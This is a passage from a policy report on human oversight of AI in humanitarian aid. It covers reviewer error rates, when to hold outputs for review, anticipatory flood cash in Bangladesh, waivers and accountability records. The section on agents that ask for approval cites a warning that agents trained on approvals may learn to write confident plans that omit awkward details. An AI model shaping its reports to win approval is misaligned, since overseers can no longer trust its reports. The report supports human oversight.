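Finally, organisations often make it harder to override a score than to approve it. If approving takes one click and overriding takes ten minutes and involves a form and a supervisor, a reviewer with 200 files to finish has a strong reason to approve. Such an obstacle doesn't always stop people, since the hotline staff overrode wrong scores despite one. A pay penalty or a daily target could well have a larger effect, but none of these experiments tested either.

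### A thousand outputs a day

Suppose an aid organisation's AI produces 1,000 outputs a day, such as replies to refugees, and 5% of them are wrong. Reviewers spend two minutes on each output and catch 60% of the errors. They correct 30 wrong outputs and miss 20, and the review takes about 33 staff hours a day.

Now suppose a manager halves the review time to one minute and detection falls to 40%. Each day, the organisation saves almost 17 hours, but ten more people get a wrong reply. At $10 an hour, the second minute cost about $167 a day, or $17 for each extra error it caught. That would be worth paying if a wrong reply costs a family $50 in food money, but not if most of the errors are misspelled street names.

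Reviewers can also spoil correct outputs. If they wrongly change just 2% of the 950 correct replies, they create 19 new errors, and the results look much worse:

| | No review | Two minutes each | One minute each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff hours | 0 | 33 | 17 |
| Errors caught | 0 | 30 | 20 |
| Errors that get through | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| New errors from reviewers | 0 | 19 | 19 |
| Wrong replies sent | 50 | 39 | 49 |

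The hurried review now takes 17 hours to prevent one wrong reply. Spoiled outputs are a realistic concern, since the law students' results imply a rate of about 3%. When students without AI rejected a claim over the size of the debt, they were right only 30% of the time. An organisation that counts only the errors its reviewers catch will miss the spoiled outputs.

All of these figures depend on the detection rate, which planners tend to guess. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of checks on American food benefits, assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors they examine. At that rate, only ten of the 50 errors would get through. The doctors in Biro's study seem to have fixed between a quarter and a third, and at that rate about 35 would get through. A plan that looks sensible at 80% may be indefensible at 30%, so the organisation should test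 its own reviewers before relying on either figure.

### The argument from policing

Relins and Birks (2026) argue in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* that giving reviewers better training or more time wouldn't solve the problem for general-purpose AI, by which they mean tools built on large language models. Their paper is about the police and has not been peer reviewed, but most of its reasoning applies equally to aid.

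When an older, narrow system produces a risk score, its developers can measure how often it is wrong. The person who receives the score doesn't have to repeat the calculation. Her job is to add what she knows about the case and decide.

When a language model summarises evidence in an analyst's place, she can usually check the summary only by reading the evidence herself. The model then saves her little time, but unless she reads all the evidence she isn't really checking. Relins and Birks conclude that an organisation can't have both the full time saving and meaningful oversight.

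A protection officer might take eight hours to read 40 interviews, only one of which mentions a militia checkpoint, and another hour to write a summary. An AI tool can draft the summary in a minute. If she then reads every interview to make sure that nothing is missing, she saves only the hour of writing. If she instead checks 20 cited statements at three minutes each, she saves eight of the nine hours and will probably catch an invented quotation, but she won't notice if the summary omits the checkpoint.

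Some evidence from medicine suggests that checking AI drafts can take up the time they save. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 online conversations between patients and their doctors. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) reports that the AI drafts often missed clinical context and needed editing, and in some cases could add to the doctors' work. The researchers inferred this by comparing drafts with real replies, rather than by timing doctors as they worked.

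The best reply to Relins and Birks is that checking an answer is sometimes much quicker than finding it. It can take ten minutes to find the date of a last payment in a 55-page file and ten seconds to confirm it once someone has highlighted the line. That is why the law students could be both faster and more accurate. But they saved a quarter of their time, far less than the near-total saving vendors often promise, and they worked from a fixed list of requirements, whereas omissions from a free-form summary are still hard to catch.

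Their contrast with narrow AI also overstates how well people can oversee narrow AI. The radiologists saw a simple category on a standard scale, the kind of output that a person is supposed to be able to oversee, and most of them still followed it when it was wrong. An agency can also sometimes measure the accuracy of a general-purpose model by limiting it to a defined task, such as choosing one of nine labels for an interview, and counting its mistakes, as the humanitarian coding benchmark did.

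Relins and Birks recommend that police forces pause their use of these tools until research shows how they behave in particular police tasks. A general pause would be hard to justify in aid work, where the alternative to an AI-drafted reply may be no reply. But an agency could reasonably pause any use where it can't describe what a reviewer would check. Relins and Birks are also right that an output's importance can change after someone has approved it. A manager might approve a rough summary for a staff newsletter, and a colleague might later use it to decide which camp gets a clinic.

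### Agents that ask for approval

AI agents make review harder because they take a series of actions. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people who supervise agents gradually become worse at it. In their account, supervisors start approving by habit because the agent keeps asking for permission, the requests are mostly harmless, and its activity is too fast and detailed to follow. Supervisors also get less practice at the underlying work, so they know less when something goes wrong.

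Suppose an AI agent updates refugees' registration records. For each request, it finds the record, changes the address, merges any duplicates and sends a confirmation. It asks a supervisor to approve every step. Sixty requests a day produce 240 steps to approve. Nearly all are trivial, but a wrong merge could combine the records of two different families and stop one family's food money. By late afternoon, the supervisor may well click "approve" on a merge as quickly as on an address change.

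Mitchell and colleagues also warn that if developers treat approvals as a sign of good work and train the next version on them, the agent may learn to produce plans that are easy to approve, with confident summaries and few awkward details. This is plausible, but they don't demonstrate it in a working system.

A fact-checking experiment, *Althea* (2026), gives some support to their claim about lost skills. In a later test, people who had originally searched for evidence themselves judged 77% of claims correctly, compared with about 58% for the groups that had used a chatbot and 49% for a control group. The experiment suggests that people learn less when a machine does the searching, but it doesn't show that experts lose skills they already have.

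Mitchell and colleagues question whether people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines, because a search engine returns a document for someone to read, whereas an agent requests permission to act. They agree that better logs and explanations would help, but doubt that these would solve the problem, since a tired supervisor won't read a longer log.

Organisations can also limit how long agents run before a person intervenes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. This suggests that most organisations haven't yet handed over long tasks. It doesn't prove that the interventions worked, and an agent can merge two families' records by its third step. For the registration agent, it would be safer to let address changes through with a daily sample check and have the supervisor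 focus on the merges.

### Do the proposed remedies work?

Mitchell and colleagues list many ways to support reviewers, but they don't test them. The evidence for the most common proposals is uneven.

Having reviewers judge a case before they see the AI's answer should help most where a wrong suggestion would lead a competent person to abandon a correct answer, as happened with the caseworkers' easy questions. It also leaves a record of who changed their mind. But the reviewer has to do the work first, which removes most of the time saving. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence that users dislike designs that make them rely less on AI. An agency could require reviewers to judge first on one file in ten, and on every file where the AI's recommendation is to stop a family's aid.

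**Written reasons.** A reviewer can paste "checked and agreed" 200 times without checking anything, so it is more useful to ask what she looked at, such as the page of a document or the time of a phone call. The experiment in *Counting the Bandages* gives some support for this, because the lookups exposed the errors, but it didn't test a rule that required them. Reasons written by the AI can increase trust in a wrong answer. Arguments against the AI's answer may be more helpful. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), an experiment with human judges and a fallible model, judges who saw arguments did better on the questions the model got wrong.

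A manager can plant known errors in the queue and count how many the reviewers catch. This is the most direct way to measure the detection rate, but it takes enough errors to give a precise estimate. If reviewers catch 12 out of 20, the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. If they catch 60 out of 100, the range narrows to roughly 50% to 70%. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones, so the measured rate may be too high. The set should include omissions, and the software must stop every planted error from reaching a refugee. Mitchell and colleagues warn that managers might use the scores to punish staff, who would then have a reason to reject anything that looked slightly odd.

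**Confidence displays.** A label such as "90% sure" helps only if about 90% of the outputs that carry it are correct. The labels must also show reviewers which outputs need more attention. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports on two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39% of one system's work but 30% of the other's. Perhaps the second was better at flagging its mistakes. An agency should test the labels on its own cases, in each language it uses, before letting staff skip outputs marked as safe.

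If a second reviewer also catches 60% of errors, and her misses are unrelated to the first reviewer's, she would find 12 of the 20 that the first missed. This would take another 33 hours a day. But if the file doesn't show any of those 20 errors, a second reviewer with the same file would catch none of them. She should have different information and make her decision before seeing the first reviewer's.

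A second AI system is cheaper and catches some different errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI checkers. The best caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, which human reviewers of summaries also struggle to catch. Litvak didn't count false alarms, so an agency can't tell how much staff time they would waste.

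**Workload limits.** Five people could review the 1,000 daily replies in the invented example, but each would have to check 200 replies, which would take almost seven hours without a break. If nobody may review for more than four hours a day, the organisation needs nine people. No experiment here establishes that four hours is the right limit, but the organisation could find its own by comparing how many planted errors staff catch in their first and last hours. If it can't afford nine people, it should give the five it has fewer outputs to review, starting with those where a mistake would do the most harm. Having five people review all 1,000 within the limit would again leave only about a minute for each reply.

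## How can review be kept without delaying urgent help?

If a reviewer takes two days to approve a food payment, she may prevent a mistake, but the family may go two days without food. Whether the check is worthwhile depends on how much harm it prevents and how much the wait causes. An organisation can avoid much of the delay by approving some decisions before the emergency and making sure others can be corrected afterwards.

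### A rule for holding an output

The choice depends on five quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the output is wrong
- *d*, the share of errors that the reviewer corrects
- *H*, the harm of an uncorrected error
- *c*, the cost of the review
- *D*, the harm of waiting for it

Without review, the expected harm is *p* × *H*. With review, the errors that the reviewer misses still do harm, which comes to *p* × (1 − *d*) × *H*, and the organisation adds the costs *c* and *D*. Review is therefore the better choice when:

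*p* × *d* × *H* > *c* + *D*

A hypothetical programme pays families $50 a month. Its model misjudges 5% of families, and reviewers correct 60% of those errors. If the model wrongly approves a single month's payment, the programme sends $50 to a family that doesn't qualify. If it wrongly refuses a family for a year, that family loses $600.

| | Approving a payment | Refusing a family |
|---|---|---|
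| Harm of an uncorrected error (*H*) | $50 | $600 |
| Harm that review prevents (*p* × *d* × *H*) | $1.50 | $18 |
| Cost of review (*c*) | $2 | $2 |
| Harm of waiting (*D*) | $10 | Almost nothing |
| Best choice | Pay first | Hold for review |

Waiting does almost no harm in the second case because a refused family would get nothing anyway. If the family already receives aid, the agency can keep paying until someone has read the file.

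Reviewing the payment would cost $12 and prevent $1.50 of harm, so holding it would make sense only if the error rate exceeded 40%. Reviewing the refusal would be worthwhile even if staff caught only 7% of the errors, and even the doctors who let most faulty drafts through met that threshold. This is a practical argument for the rule against automatic rejection.

The choice is harder when both an error and a delay could kill someone. CDAC Network gives the example of live spoken translation during medical triage. Suppose an error there does $20,000 of harm. With the same *p* and *d*, an interpreter's check prevents $600 of harm. If the patient is bleeding and the interpreter is an hour away, the nurse should use the machine's translation, because waiting might do $2,000 of harm. She should wait if an interpreter can answer the phone within two minutes, since that delay might do $50 of harm.

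### What the rule leaves out

The dollar values are the weakest part of the rule. For a family with no other income, losing $600 could leave an illness untreated, a harm far greater than $600. An agency that sets *H* low enough can justify skipping almost any check, so the team that wants to release the outputs shouldn't set it. It helps to try several values. The refusal is worth reviewing at any *H* above about $67, and the payment only above $400, so people can disagree widely about *H* and still agree on what to do.

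Errors can also become more likely just when waiting is most harmful. CDAC Network warns that a mass displacement may invalidate a model's training data without anyone noticing. A 5% error rate measured last month may then be far below the current rate, and staff would need to check a sample of new cases to find out.

The rule also ignores correct outputs that reviewers change to wrong ones. If reviewers overturn 2% of correct refusals, and each mistake sends $600 to a family that doesn't qualify, the average cost of reviewing a refusal rises by $11.40. The benefit of review still exceeds its cost, but by only $4.60 per refusal.

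Staff time is limited too. If a refusal takes six minutes to check, an hour of checking refusals prevents $180 of harm. If checking a map takes two hours and prevents $300 of harm, each hour prevents $150. A short-staffed team should start with the refusals. The map then has to wait longer, because it still isn't safe to publish without a check.

Finally, some rights shouldn't be part of the calculation. Otherwise, small benefits from a map to enough people would outweigh the lives of one family whose hiding place it revealed. Usefulness to enough outsiders could also outweigh a community's refusal to share its knowledge. An agency should rule out such trades first and apply the formula only to the remaining choices.

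### Approving the money before the flood

*Anticipatory action* means that organisations agree in advance to release money when a forecast crosses a set threshold, so that help arrives before the disaster. Officials review and approve the rule when there is no emergency, so taking another week over it doesn't delay urgent help.

The UN tried this in Bangladesh before the monsoon floods of July 2020. The forecasts came from river-flow models that few people would call AI, but the approvals could work the same way with forecasts from a neural network.

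*Anticipatory Humanitarian Action* (2020), the plan for the pilot, set out the thresholds, actions and budget. The UN's Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF) set aside $5.34 million, most of it for WFP to send poor families about $53 each. The rest paid for items such as livestock feed, waterproof storage and health kits for women and girls.

The plan had two triggers, both based on forecasts for the Jamuna River at the Bahadurabad gauging station. The readiness trigger required a ten-day forecast of a more than 50% chance that the flow would pass 100,000 cubic metres a second, a level expected about once in five years. The activation trigger required a five-day forecast that the water would rise 0.85 metres above the government's danger level.

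| Date in 2020 | What happened | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| 25–26 June | The UN approved the plan | The UN's senior official in Bangladesh and the agencies, then the UN's head of emergency relief |
| 4 July | The forecast reached the readiness trigger, and WFP began to verify families by phone | Under the plan, a team led by the Bangladesh Red Crescent confirmed the trigger |
| 11 July | The forecast reached the activation trigger, which committed WFP to paying | The same team |
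| 14 July | More than half of the families that WFP paid received their money | Officials had already approved this in June |
| 17 July | The date for which forecasters had predicted the peak at the gauging station | Nobody |

In July, CERF only had to send approval letters it had written beforehand, because it had no application to consider. The UN's senior official could still call a meeting, but only to discuss the situation and coordinate with the government.

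In 2020, CERF released $5.2 million as soon as the first flood warning came, according to WFP's *UN helps monsoon-affected river communities*. After the previous severe flood, in 2019, CERF-funded cash reached families 100 days after the peak. Anticipation Hub's *Generating evidence on the impact of WFP's anticipatory cash transfers* describes the 2020 transfer as the fastest in the fund's history.

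### Did the early money help?

*The Importance of Being Early* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) compared families that received the cash with similar families that didn't. Three months later, children in the families that received it were 5% more likely to have eaten at least three meals the day before. These families also reported 18.7% higher life satisfaction and had lost fewer assets. In a second survey, they were 62% less likely to recall going a full day without eating during the flood.

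Families who received the cash were more likely to have bought food and moved people and animals to safety before the water peaked. That is good reason to think the timing mattered, since money that arrives in October can't pay for an evacuation in July. But the main comparison was between cash and no cash, so it doesn't show how much more early cash helped than the same amount would have later. WFP's callers hadn't told families that a flood was coming, so the payment may also have served as a warning.

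The study wasn't randomised. The comparison families were on the same aid lists but didn't have a working account with bKash, the mobile-money company that WFP used. The two groups looked alike in the available data, apart from a small difference in schooling, but the researchers had no pre-flood data on income or wealth.

The same comparison group also shows a drawback of acting quickly. Because it was short of time, WFP signed a contract with only one of 16 mobile-money companies, bKash. It had targeted 40,000 households and reached 38,000 by phone, but paid only 23,434. The unpaid households included eligible families that used another company or whose bKash account had lapsed, which can happen after six months without use or a change of SIM card. The officials who approved the flood trigger could have checked it perfectly and still missed this problem. A second contract, signed before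 the monsoon, would have let WFP pay some of these families.

### Sixteen minutes and ten days

The UN used the arrangement again in 2024. CERF received the warning on 4 July and sent out $6.2 million within 16 minutes, according to OCHA's *Global Humanitarian Overview 2024 Monthly Updates* (2024), and agencies reached more than 500,000 people before the floods.

The agencies got their money in 16 minutes, but families wait longer. In 2020, ten days passed between the first warning and the first payments, and WFP used that time to phone households and confirm their names, addresses and account numbers. The calls it made before 11 July didn't delay payments, because WFP couldn't pay anyone until the second trigger. Other agencies could find the slowest step in their own programmes and check the outputs while that step runs, which would reduce *D* in the formula to almost zero.

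### False alarms and missed floods

According to the plan's analysis of past data, the triggers would have produced a readiness alert followed by an activation in about 40% of cases, and a readiness alert with no activation in 30%. In the remaining cases, the activation would have come without an earlier alert. If these are shares of the same total, about three in seven readiness alerts would have been false alarms.

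The two stages keep the cost of a false alarm low. The first stage funds only essential preparation, such as making lists and phone calls, and families receive cash only after the more immediate forecast. A false alarm at the second stage costs more, because families receive cash for a flood that doesn't come. The money isn't wasted, since the families are still poor, but less is left for the next flood. The pilot didn't test how a false alarm would play out, because the flood came in 2020.

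Missed floods are harder to notice, because a forecast that stays below the threshold produces no payment to review. The plan allowed CERF to send its letters at the second trigger if the first had not been reached, though this gave agencies only five days to prepare. If neither forecast predicts the flood, families depend on ordinary relief, so someone must still have the authority to request money without a trigger.

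The people who approve a threshold have to choose between these errors. In a hypothetical decade with three severe floods, a strict threshold triggers two payouts and misses one flood. A looser threshold triggers five payouts and catches all three floods. If each payout is $1 million, the looser threshold costs $3 million more. The extra money provides early help in one more severe flood and two payments to poor families in years without one. Either choice could be reasonable, and donors and local people can debate it in March without delaying help.

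The Red Cross has people confirm that the trigger for action has been met. On 9 July 2024, a Bangladesh Red Crescent committee met and agreed that the forecast sufficiently met a condition in its flood protocol, according to the international Red Cross federation (IFRC, 2024). A meeting like this can catch a broken data feed or a misread number, and it takes little of the 15 days available. It would become a problem if the committee began to reconsider whether to help at all.

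The protocol aimed to assist 50,000 people, but it reached 28,948, according to IFRC's final report. Prior approval releases the money, but staff still have to deliver the help. The protocol ran from July 2021 to October 2024, and its end date means someone has to review the thresholds again as the river and the villages change.

CDAC Network's advice on AI agents covers automated thresholds for anticipatory action. CDAC Network says that before such a system goes live, the organisation should define what the system may do without a person, set up a full log, test a way to interrupt it and make someone accountable for each automated step. If software had confirmed the trigger and sent the letters in 2024, instead of a Red Crescent team, a person would have had 16 minutes to notice a faulty reading.

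### Pay first, check later

An earthquake comes without a ten-day warning, but an agency can still pay a first instalment to everyone who applies and check whether they qualify before paying the second. This is *provisional aid*. Suppose that 10,000 families apply for $50 each, 8,000 of them qualify, and checking takes three weeks. Paying everyone immediately sends $100,000 to families that don't qualify, or $12.50 for each family that does. That seems worth spending to get money to people sleeping outdoors three weeks sooner.

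It can go wrong in several ways. With a fixed budget, the $100,000 is money 2,000 other families won't get. If the later check never happens, the hurried first list becomes permanent, and people who couldn't apply in the first week stay off it. The agency might also demand its money back, which puts a family that answered honestly into debt for food it has already eaten. Other families may hear of this and not apply next time.

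The agency should therefore promise at the start that families can keep the first payment unless they lied to get it. It also needs a date and a budget for the check. If the check leads to a refusal, someone should review that refusal as a new output before the aid stops.

Provisional release suits only outputs that an agency can correct later, which rules out published locations and medical doses.

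### Checking exceptions and samples

Al-Emadi and colleagues used about two million tweets to make earthquake maps for Türkiye. A person spending ten seconds on each tweet would need more than 5,500 hours to read them all. In their 500-tweet test, the language model found 99% of the reports of missing people, but 48% of the tweets it flagged were not such reports.

That combination is useful for a search team. If the model flagged 20,000 tweets, ten people could read them in under six hours, discard about half and pass on the rest. The same approach would fail for tweets about shelter, because the model missed most of them and reviewers would never see those. Reviewing only exceptions therefore works when a model flags too much rather than too little.

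A random sample can uncover missed cases, but usually too late for the people concerned. If staff check 100 of the first 1,000 payments and stop the system when more than ten are wrong, they could protect the next 9,000 families from the same fault, but they would not correct errors among the 900 unchecked payments. A sample can also hide a local failure. If every payment to one village of 50 families is wrong, the sample will contain only about five of them, too few to stop the system. Staff should therefore look at where the errors are as well as how many there are.

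CDAC Network accepts spot checks and other light review when errors would do little harm and the use is internal. It treats all other outputs as recommendations for a human expert to evaluate. Taken literally, this would delay the $50 payment, because the test includes the harm from a mistake but not the harm from waiting. Experts can avoid this delay by evaluating and approving the payment rule before the emergency.

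### Someone who answers at night

Some outputs are needed urgently but are too dangerous to release without review, such as a map for rescue teams that shows where a persecuted minority is sheltering. For these, an organisation can have an *on-call approver*, who is reachable at any hour and has the authority to refuse release.

The arrangement fails if too many requests arrive at once. If each request takes ten minutes, 40 requests in one night take nearly seven hours, and the last person waits until morning. It also fails if the phone network goes down, if the approver can't read the language, or if she is so tired that she approves everything. CDAC Network asks organisations to make clear who covers for the accountable person when they are away. The substitute needs the same power to refuse requests. Some of Sudan's volunteers already share approval across a group, which helps when one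 of them loses their connection.

The organisation must also decide in advance what happens when no reviewer answers. For instance, the system could wait 15 minutes and then send a flood warning whose text an expert has already approved, while keeping the map locked. It should never release an output that no one has approved in any form, however long the wait.

### Waivers that run out

An *emergency waiver* suspends a check for a short time. After a cyclone, an agency that normally requires two people to approve a cash list might accept one approval for 72 hours. The waiver should name the check, the outputs it covers, the reason, the person who allowed it and the hour it ends. At that hour, the software should automatically require the second approval again, because the staff who would otherwise restore it will be busy with the cyclone.

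Repeated renewal is the obvious danger. If managers renew a three-day waiver ten times, it lasts 33 days, although nobody decided that a month without the check was acceptable. Each renewal should need a different approver, who first looks at a sample of what went out under the waiver. Staff may also use the waiver to cancel old cases as well as to approve new ones, so a waiver for payments shouldn't apply to refusals.

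CDAC Network has a similar rule for regular reassessments of a system after launch. The accountable person may postpone one but must document and justify the decision. Adding an end date would strengthen the rule.

### Is urgency a reason or an excuse?

The case for faster decisions is strong. Families in Bangladesh waited 100 days for cash in 2019, and the delay wasn't caused by an algorithm's mistake. People can also select recipients poorly, as Togo's original rule for emergency cash showed. An agency doesn't protect applicants by demanding near-perfection from a model while thousands of their applications go unread in its own backlog.

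It is just as reasonable to worry that agencies will use urgency as an excuse to skip review. CDAC Network recommends pausing, redesigning or stopping an AI project if its main rationale is urgency, cost pressure or donor expectations and there is no evidence of better results for affected people. Aid budgets have fallen sharply, which gives managers an incentive to describe a saving as an emergency measure. In a crisis that lasts for years, almost anything can seem urgent, even a selection round scheduled months in advance.

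The Bangladesh case supports acting quickly, but not dropping safeguards. The UN saved time by agreeing on triggers, plans and money beforehand, and WFP still phoned families before paying them. Anyone who wants to skip a review because help is urgent should first show that the review is causing the delay. If the money takes three weeks to arrive, cancelling a two-hour check of the list won't get help to people any sooner.

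CDAC Network's SAFE AI framework also puts most of the work before the crisis. It is best suited to operations that are already running and can help organisations plan for sudden disasters. Organisations caught unprepared can start with its "quick wins", such as guidance on writing an AI policy and a list of dos and don'ts for staff. During a crisis, teams should return to its tools for help in responding, "not to slow down your reaction".

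The framework's time estimates show that little of the assessment can wait until the alert. Assessing the lowest-risk uses takes one or two days, and assessing tools that influence targeting takes one to two weeks. There is no fixed time for assessing tools that directly affect access to aid. An agency with ten days' warning of a flood would struggle to assess a new targeting tool and then use it. It would do better to rely on a method it has already tested, or to pay everyone in the villages most at risk.

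CDAC Network also wants an incident plan in place before any tool in the upper two of its three risk tiers goes live. The plan should set out who reports a problem, what leads to a pause or withdrawal, and how the organisation will tell and support the people affected. If a pause would interrupt access to aid, people need advance notice and clear information about the alternative, so the agency needs to have one ready. An agency whose only backup is a two-year-old paper list will find it very hard to switch off a faulty model on the day of a cyclone.

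## Who answers for an approved output, and how can it be challenged?

A reviewer should answer for what she could see and change, and the people who chose the system should answer for the rest. An organisation that doesn't separate these responsibilities can end up with thousands of signed approvals and nobody who can explain why one family got nothing. The family then has no one to dispute the decision with, and the reviewer may take the blame for a fault she couldn't have found.

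### What a sign-off should record

A proper sign-off comes from a named person who knows the programme's rules, has enough information and time to judge the case, and can refuse without being punished. The reviewer also has to record what they saw and why they agreed, because a signature alone doesn't show whether they studied the file or just clicked "approve".

Here is a sample record from the imaginary cash programme, which has money for 60,000 families.

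| Entry | Household 20417 |
|---|---|
| AI output | Model version 3.2 ranked the household 61,250th on 4 May |
| Decision | No cash from June to August |
| Reviewer | A named caseworker who has passed the eligibility training, speaks the family's language and can overrule the ranking herself |
| What she saw | The registration file, the score and the three facts that affected it most |
| What she checked elsewhere | She phoned the family twice on 12 May, but nobody answered |
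| What she couldn't confirm | The father's bakery job, which staff last confirmed in January |
| Reason | A wage of $180 a month puts this family of four above the cutoff |
| Time and workload | 14 minutes; file 23 of 24 that day |
| Notice to the family | A text and a voice message on 20 May, with the reason and how to appeal |

The most useful entry is the job that she couldn't confirm. The refusal depends on it, so anyone who reopens the case knows where to look first, and a careful supervisor might send someone to visit before the refusal takes effect. A record that said only "Reviewed and agreed" would have hidden the problem. The time entry is useful too, because if every record showed 40 seconds, the programme would have a staffing problem, and it would be unfair to blame one caseworker's carelessness.

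Writing each record might take three minutes, so 1,200 refusals would take about 60 hours. That is a lot for a small team. It could keep full records only for refusals, suspended payments and overruled outputs, and write one line for everything else. The records are sensitive, so they need the same protection as the family's file.

### Can the reviewer still exercise judgement?

A form can look complete even if the person filling it in had no real choice. *State Reliance on AI for Humanitarian Activities in Armed Conflict* (Lewis and Wiheba, 2026) proposes a test for whether the choice was real. Lewis and Wiheba, who work at Harvard Law School's programme on international law and armed conflict, wrote the paper for governments, not aid agencies. They start from the premise that international humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict, places its duties on people acting for a warring party.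 Those people can use software to help with the work, but they can't transfer the duty to it.

They therefore ask whether the legally responsible person can still exercise enough "cognitive agency" while relying on the AI. She must know what the law requires of her and try in good faith to do it. She must also be able to evaluate the output, challenge it where necessary and take responsibility for the decision.

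A government would reach that question in five steps:

1. Identify the legal duties and the humanitarian purpose.
2. Work out what judgements those duties require.
3. Establish which of these judgements the AI would influence, and how strongly.
4. Ask whether relying on it would help or harm the humanitarian purpose.
5. Decide whether the responsible person could still exercise enough judgement of her own.

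One of their examples is a facial-recognition app at a food distribution site. It compares each person's face with a database of people registered for relief and reports a match, a non-match or an uncertain result, which an official reviews. The law forbids adverse distinction in relief, which means treating people worse because of something like their religion or ethnicity. The official must therefore make sure that people in need get food without discrimination, and comparing faces is only a small part of that task. A woman may fail to match because nobody registered her, or because the app makes more errors with faces like hers.

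The official would probably pass the test if he could ask for other proof, talk to people who know her and give her food while a colleague checks. If a guard sends her away as soon as the screen turns red, the official fails, even if the official's name is on every result.

Lewis and Wiheba don't define how much agency is "sufficient", and they deliberately avoid saying which uses are acceptable in general, so two government lawyers could visit the same site and disagree. The test also concerns what a person is able to do, but the experiments with caseworkers and radiologists showed that able people often follow a wrong suggestion anyway. The test is best for ruling out arrangements in which review would be meaningless.

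### The last person in line

The strongest objection to named sign-offs comes from Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation. She argued in 2019 that a human operator can become a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame for an automated system they barely controlled, which protects the system and the company behind it.

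In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal investigators concluded that she had been looking at her phone. They also criticised Uber for poor oversight of its drivers and for doing too little about the complacency that automation causes. Because the driver was partly at fault, the company's share of the blame was easier to overlook.

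The caseworker who refused household 20417 is in a similar position. She didn't collect the data, choose the model or decide that she should read 24 files a day. If a journalist finds the family hungry in July, the agency can name her as the person who made the decision.

Removing her name wouldn't solve this, because a family needs someone who has to give an answer. But that should be whoever could have prevented the mistake, which depends on what went wrong.

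| What went wrong | Who should answer |
|---|---|
| The file contained proof that the job had ended, and the reviewer ignored it | The reviewer |
| She had 200 files to read that day | The manager who set the target |
| The model ranks large families too low | Whoever approved the model |
| The supplier changed the model without telling anyone | The supplier, and whoever signed a contract that allowed it |
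| The family's complaint went unread | The head of the complaints service |

A good record can protect the reviewer by showing what information she lacked. But managers design the form, and if its only choices are "approve" and "reject", she has to vouch for something she couldn't check. The form should include "not enough information to decide", and a manager who releases the output anyway should sign for it. An organisation that can't give its reviewers enough time should label its outputs as unreviewed and release them under a manager's name, instead of collecting signatures from junior staff.

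### The senior owner and the Transparency Card

The SAFE AI framework places a *senior responsible owner* above the reviewers. CDAC Network wants organisations to name this person at the first stage of a project and give them the authority to pause, change or shut down the system. Organisations should publish the owner's name, role and contact details before launch. The owner is the right person to answer for a model that misranks large families, because caseworkers cannot fix that error one file at a time.

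The team that builds a system shouldn't also approve its launch. The builders may have spent a year on the project and promised a donor a launch date, so they have an incentive to see a disappointing test as a minor problem. An existing risk committee or ethics board can approve the launch instead, and the organisation's governing board remains accountable for the result. A charity with ten staff will struggle to separate the roles, but it could ask a partner organisation for a second opinion.

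Before anyone approves the launch, the organisation should record how well the system must perform. If it accepts a model that misses 10% of qualifying families, it should write that down. Otherwise, if the figure reaches 18% a year later, nobody will be able to show that the model got worse.

These decisions go into the *Transparency Card*, a running record of the system's purpose, data, suppliers, known weaknesses, accountable people and complaint routes. According to CDAC Network, the short version for low-risk internal uses should take less than an hour to complete, while riskier systems need a much longer one. The organisation should publish a summary before the launch, while people can still object. Affected people should get the relevant parts in their own languages, through channels they already use. A frontline worker should be able to share the card during an ordinary conversation.

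The card describes the system and doesn't explain why household 20417 got nothing, so an agency needs both the card and the individual records.

CDAC Network also recommends that organisations check whether oversight works in practice, at least every three months for riskier systems. They should ask staff whether they feel able to override the AI, and count how often staff do so and with what result. If staff never override it, the organisation should find out whether they lack time, authority or training. It should also confirm that the senior owner still works there and knows they have that role, which is sensible because people in this sector change posts often. A complex, high-risk system with no recorded problems should also arouse suspicion.

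### The independent audit is still a plan

Organisations that follow SAFE AI still approve their own launches, monitor their own systems and decide for themselves whether to continue. CDAC Network admits that organisations can't verify their own internal governance, and plans a second phase in which an independent body would audit AI systems across the sector, at no cost to organisations in the Global South.

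When the framework came out in May 2026, neither that body nor the planned public collection of Transparency Cards existed. The collection would let a refugee or a donor compare one agency's system with another's. The framework doesn't certify organisations. Pooled funds, which combine money from several donors and often pass it to local groups, attach no conditions about AI governance.

An organisation can pay for an outside check now, but few can afford it. CDAC Network cites a May 2025 industry estimate of £100,000 to £150,000 for one thorough six-week assessment. A cheaper alternative is to combine the supplier's own test results with the agency's sample tests and a review by another agency or a university. That is much better than nothing, but the supplier wants to keep the contract, and the other agency may want a favourable review in return. Until independent audits begin, a published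 card mostly contains claims that no outsider has checked.

### When the software changes after approval

An organisation may also use AI that nobody approved. *Reinventing Humanitarian Aid Procurement for the Age of AI* (Coppi, 2026) draws on 70 interviews that the digital rights group Access Now conducted with people in aid, government, research and business. Coppi found that aid organisations often acquire algorithmic tools through updates and add-ons to software they already have, without formally deciding to adopt them.

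For example, an update to a case-management program might start sorting files by "urgency". Caseworkers open the files in the new order, and people whose files are at the bottom wait longer. The agency now has an AI ranking with no senior owner, no card and no agreed performance standard, and some caseworkers may not know that software chose the order.

Coppi argues that organisations still buy software mainly on price, as if it were a fixed product. This gives them little protection when the software keeps changing. He wants them to assume that any outside digital system may contain algorithmic tools, especially if they can't audit it. Interviews can't establish how common the problem is, but his assumption is safe. A small charity can't investigate every program it uses, so it should start with those that hold records about people.

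Much of the remedy has to be in the contract, because a customer has the most influence before signing. The contract terms that CDAC Network recommends include:

- notice of changes to the model, with an explanation of their likely effects;
- a right to delay updates to high-risk or public-facing systems until someone has assessed them;
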